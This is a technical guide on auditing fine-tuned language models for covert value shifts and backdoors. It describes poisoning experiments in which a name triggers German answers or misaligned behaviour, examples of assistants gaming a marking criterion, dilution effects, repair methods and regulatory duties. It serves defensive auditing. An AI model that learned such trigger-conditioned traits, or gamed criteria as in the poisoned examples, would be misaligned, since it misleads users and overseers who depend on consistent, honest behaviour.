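A backdoor does not prove intent, because ordinary training practice can also produce the cue that separates the affected examples from the rest. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen when a developer trains one student on the outputs of several specialist models. If the legal specialist has an unwanted trait, the student may learn to show it only on legal questions, and a test without legal questions would miss it.

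To judge intent, an auditor needs records of how people made the data:

- The instructions to writers and annotators, and the teacher's full system prompt, with every earlier version. A written request for a slant settles more than any statistical test of the file.
- The answers that someone rejected. If the teacher wrote five answers to each question and the supplier always kept the one most favourable to markets, the slant is in the selection, and the finished file doesn't show it.
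- Logs of who added, changed or approved each batch, and when. Edits made just after a filter's results came back, and only to the examples it had flagged, are suspicious.
- The training code and settings, including which tokens counted towards the loss.

Even complete records may show only that someone knew about the slant and left it in. Without records, the auditor can report a cause but should not claim to know the motive.

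### Diluting the data

Mixing in clean data is an obvious remedy because it doesn't require knowing which examples are at fault. Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of clean data, made up of answers to programming, productivity and how-to questions, to the training data of the two economics models. The left-leaning model's average shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10, and the right-leaning model's shrank more, from −0.20 to −0.02. The right-leaning model still shifted significantly only on the environment (−0.10) and science (−0.04). Its shift on criminal justice, the largest before mixing, went to zero.

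Graham and colleagues think the right-leaning shift faded more because it ran against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. The asymmetry could also arise if the mixed training narrowed the gap between the two models while moving both slightly to the left. The gap fell from 0.40 to 0.12, so mixing removed about 70 per cent of the difference that the slant had made. Training a model on the generic answers alone would show whether they cause a leftward shift. Whatever the reason, users of the left-leaning model would still get one that is 0.10 away from where it started.

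### When clean data makes things worse

Diluting the suspect data with ordinary data can also bring out a hidden behaviour. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

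A second experiment is closer to an accident a careful developer might have. In its poisoned examples, the assistant gamed the marking criterion on small tasks. Each example had an inoculation prompt, which is a system prompt that openly asks for the bad behaviour during training, in the hope that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

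| Training data (970 examples) | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% | about 4–5% |
| All poisoned | 6.7% | close to the original |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The total stayed at 970, so the clean examples replaced poisoned ones. About 194 poisoned examples in a mixture did more harm under the cue than 970 did alone. (Clarke and colleagues took each run's highest rate during training, which flatters all the trained models somewhat.)

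Their explanation is a small regression. Let t be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and s the part it attributes to the trigger, such as the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so training only pushes their sum towards the full trait, θ. Training also keeps the model close to its starting point, which puts a price on each part. The quantity to minimise is

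n_p · (θ − t − s)² + a · t² + c · s²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and a and c are the prices. Clarke and colleagues assume that a network represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name, which makes a much smaller than c. At the minimum, a · t = c · s. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the model attributes 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the name. A chat question that mentions Michael but has no number list in it then brings out almost nothing.

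Each clean example contains the task without the trait, so it counts as evidence against blaming the task. With n_c clean examples, the price of t rises from a to a + q · n_c, where q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that match the poisoned examples in everything but the trigger. Solving for the share of the trait that goes to the trigger gives

s/θ = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) ]

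The share is 3 per cent with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 1,500 closely matching clean examples raises it to 44 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 per cent. Adding unrelated data in any amount leaves it at 3 per cent.

The measurements mostly agree with the regression. In the second experiment, replacing the clean answers with a general instruction dataset gave 9.7 per cent misaligned answers under the cue, and replacing them with school mathematics problems gave 6.0 per cent. In the German models, training on the poisoned lists alone moved the activations slightly towards German on every prompt, but not enough to change the answers. After training on the mixture, they moved about six times as far in that direction when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all when it didn't. But the regression can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach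 Gemma-3 the trait without any clean data.

Anyone who approves datasets one at a time, after a trial run on each, will miss this backdoor, because it exists only in a model trained on both the poisoned lists and the clean ones. The auditor therefore has to test the mixture that the developer will use.

Tracing becomes harder for the same reason. Taking out either file removes the backdoor, so runs that leave out one file at a time would blame the clean file as much as the poisoned one. The auditor should train on file A alone, on file B alone and on both, and compute

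I = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

where D is the difference from a control model. A value near zero means that the files act separately. In the German case, with D as the share of German answers under the cue, I is 72 points.

Who wrote the clean data can also matter. When a misaligned teacher wrote the poisoned number lists, the misalignment rate under the cue peaked at 74.6 per cent if the same teacher also wrote the clean lists, and at 33.6 per cent if the original model wrote them. An auditor who changes the writer should therefore change it for the whole mixture, not only the suspect part.

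Dilution still seems to work when nothing distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, but when something does, it can hide the misalignment. In another of their experiments, 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no cue made Qwen3-8B misaligned in 19 to 25 per cent of its answers. Adding 30,000 general answers reduced that to between 3.4 and 6.4 per cent, close to the original model's 4.8 per cent. When the same 1,500 examples carried an inoculation prompt, the diluted model was misaligned about as rarely without the prompt, but in 49 to 54 per cent of its answers with it.

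The experiments used small open models and purpose-built data, and they didn't measure political stances. Clarke and colleagues do cite a separate study in which Keshavs planted a hidden political bias with a trigger in Qwen3.5-9B by poisoning 0.5 to 20 per cent of 20,000 examples. The effect did not grow in proportion to the poisoned share.

A sensible precaution is to remove whatever marks the source of each batch before mixing, such as names, templates or a standing system prompt. When Clarke and colleagues took the names out of every example, the German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardising such features as a defence but haven't tested this on realistic data, where the mark could be as diffuse as an academic tone. After any dilution, the auditor should repeat the stance questions in the style and setting of the suspect examples.

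### Other repairs

The most dependable repair is to discard the suspect data and retrain from the original model. The retrained model loses whatever those data were meant to teach, and the repair works only if the auditor has found all of the responsible data. Having a known model write new answers to the same questions preserves more of the intended teaching, but the new answers must be generated and checked. Rewording the old answers takes less work but is less effective.

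Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried to let a model learn a slant on one topic without carrying it over to others. For each of six topics, they trained one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right, then looked for neurons (single units in the model's layers) whose activations differed most between the two. About 4 per cent of neurons ranked near the top for every topic. They then trained the original model on right-leaning data with these "general political neurons" frozen, so that training could not change their output weights.

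In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical shift on topics outside the training data, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from 0.85 to 0.43 after training on crime, but only from 0.55 to 0.51 after training on science. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6 per cent. That figure matches the average drop in the score, 0.207, which is about a third of the original average spread of 0.63.

Either way, most of the spread remained. The estimate is also noisy. Freezing randomly chosen neurons should have made little difference, but after training on race it raised the spread from 0.52 to 0.72, a change as large as the average benefit. The test prompts, as printed, also told the models to write from "a leaning perspective", so the test measured which side a model takes when told to take one.

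The method's main drawback for an auditor is that it needs twelve openly partisan models before the repair can start. It also deliberately leaves the slant on the training topic in place. Zhang and colleagues tested it on openly political answers, in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the same neurons are responsible when training on dry economics text shifts a model's answers about prisons.

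A related idea is to penalise the model during training for departing from its old answers on other subjects:

loss = loss on the new examples + λ · KL(new answers, old answers)

The second term is the KL divergence on prompts outside the training topic, and λ sets its weight. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a KL penalty let a model learn harmful behaviour narrowly, although the general version fits the training data better. They studied misalignment, not politics. An auditor who used the stance questions for the penalty would need new ones for the final test, because the penalty would have discouraged the model from changing its answers to the old ones.

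Consistency training works on the finished model's answers, whatever caused the slant. For each topic, Phan and colleagues prepared one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated where each of the model's answers fell between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was highest at 3. The program multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that the model couldn't earn a reward by hedging. On a second set of prompts, training rewarded the model for helping directly with requests from either side.

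With about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its average helpfulness rose from 51.6 to 95.1. On the separate test of how the model values lives, the distance from equal treatment by race fell from 1.58 to 0.52. A distance of 0.52 corresponds to a typical exchange rate of about 3 to 1.

Those are large improvements, but Phan and colleagues started from an ordinary model, not one with a covert value shift. The training can correct only what its prompts bring out, so it would not penalize a bias that appears after a particular cue if that cue never came up. The judge also defines the middle, so any slant in the judge or in the two sample answers would pass into the repaired model.

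| Repair | Main cost | Tried on neutral-looking data? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and retrain | Loses what the data taught | Partly; filters that removed only flagged examples mostly failed |
| New answers from a known model | Generation and review of the whole file | Not as a repair |
| Reword the answers | One more model pass over the file | Yes; reduced hidden preferences, unevenly |
| Dilute with generic data | More training | Yes; about half the left-leaning economics shift remained |
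| Freeze political neurons | Twelve partisan models, access to weights | No; openly political data |
| KL penalty | Control of the training code, extra computation | No; misalignment |
| Consistency training | Reinforcement learning with a strong judge | No; ordinary political slant |

After any repair, the auditor should test the model as if it were new, topic by topic, with the reserve questions and with cues.

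### Who has to check

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate the training data. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants and those meant to influence how people vote. A model fine-tuned on workplace advice and then used to rank candidates would be high-risk, but a general economics assistant usually would not.

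The relevant provision for an accidental shift is instead Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and to examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. This could well cover a shift that makes a model mark down applicants for their politics, but it is much less clear that it covers one that makes a model harsher on sentencing.

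Makers of general-purpose models have to document the provenance of their training data and their methods for detecting bias. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if the change is substantial, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power that the original training used. Two hundred economics answers come nowhere near that. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines these by their consequences, such as injury or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so a change in Δ is not an incident by itself. (The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so an auditor needs to check which of them apply on the date of the audit.)

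In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documentation, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

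The word "intentionally" matters because an auditor can show that a model has moved but can rarely show that anyone meant it to. A developer whose model shifted by accident might comply with the rule on what developers do and still leave the agency with a model that isn't neutral. The order doesn't specify how to measure neutrality, on which topics, or against what baseline. A model could move by 0.10 and end up closer to the centre than before.

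Neither set of rules requires an independent audit for covert value shifts, or names a test, a control dataset or a size of shift that counts as a failure. An auditor therefore can't certify that a model is "neutral under the order" or "free of poisoning under the Act". The auditor can supply evidence to help a provider, an agency or a court decide, if the report states its thresholds and who chose them.

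### What the report should contain

A useful finding is specific enough for another auditor to repeat. An auditor might write, "After training on files A and B together, agreement with right-wing statements on immigration was 6 points higher than in the control model (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 11.3, three runs of each, default system prompt)." A finding such as "The model showed no significant political bias" is too vague to check.

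A report that finds no shift needs as much detail as one that finds a shift. It should give the smallest shift the test could reliably have detected, since a test that reliably detects a 10-point shift could still miss a 5-point one. It should also list the topics and cues that nobody tested.

The rest of the report should cover:

- **Materials.** The exact model versions, checksums of the data files, the proportions of the final mixture, the training settings, and anything the auditor asked for and did not get.
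- **The plan.** The questions, judge, main topics and thresholds, with the date on which the auditor fixed them, and every later change.
- **Screening and forecasts.** Each filter's catch rate and false alarm rate, and each forecast as written before training, including the wrong ones.
- **Results.** Shifts by topic, against both the original and the control model, with refusal rates and every training run.
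- **Cause.** What the auditor removed, rewrote or swapped, what happened to the shift each time, and which explanations the runs could not separate.
- **Intent.** A separate account of the records, and of who could have changed the data, with no conclusion about motive that rests on the data alone.
- **Repair.** What the developer changed, the results of the new tests, and any loss of ability on the task.
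- **Interests.** Who paid for the audit, who chose the topics, and who could edit the report before publication.

If the audit finds a working trigger, the public report can describe its type and effect, while the exact wording goes only to the developer and others who need it to repair the model.

The report should also list the changes that could make its result out of date. A new system prompt, another round of fine-tuning or a different judge can change the measured stance. Adding a new batch of clean data can also change it, if an old batch in the mixture carries a trait that the model has not yet learned to connect with a cue.
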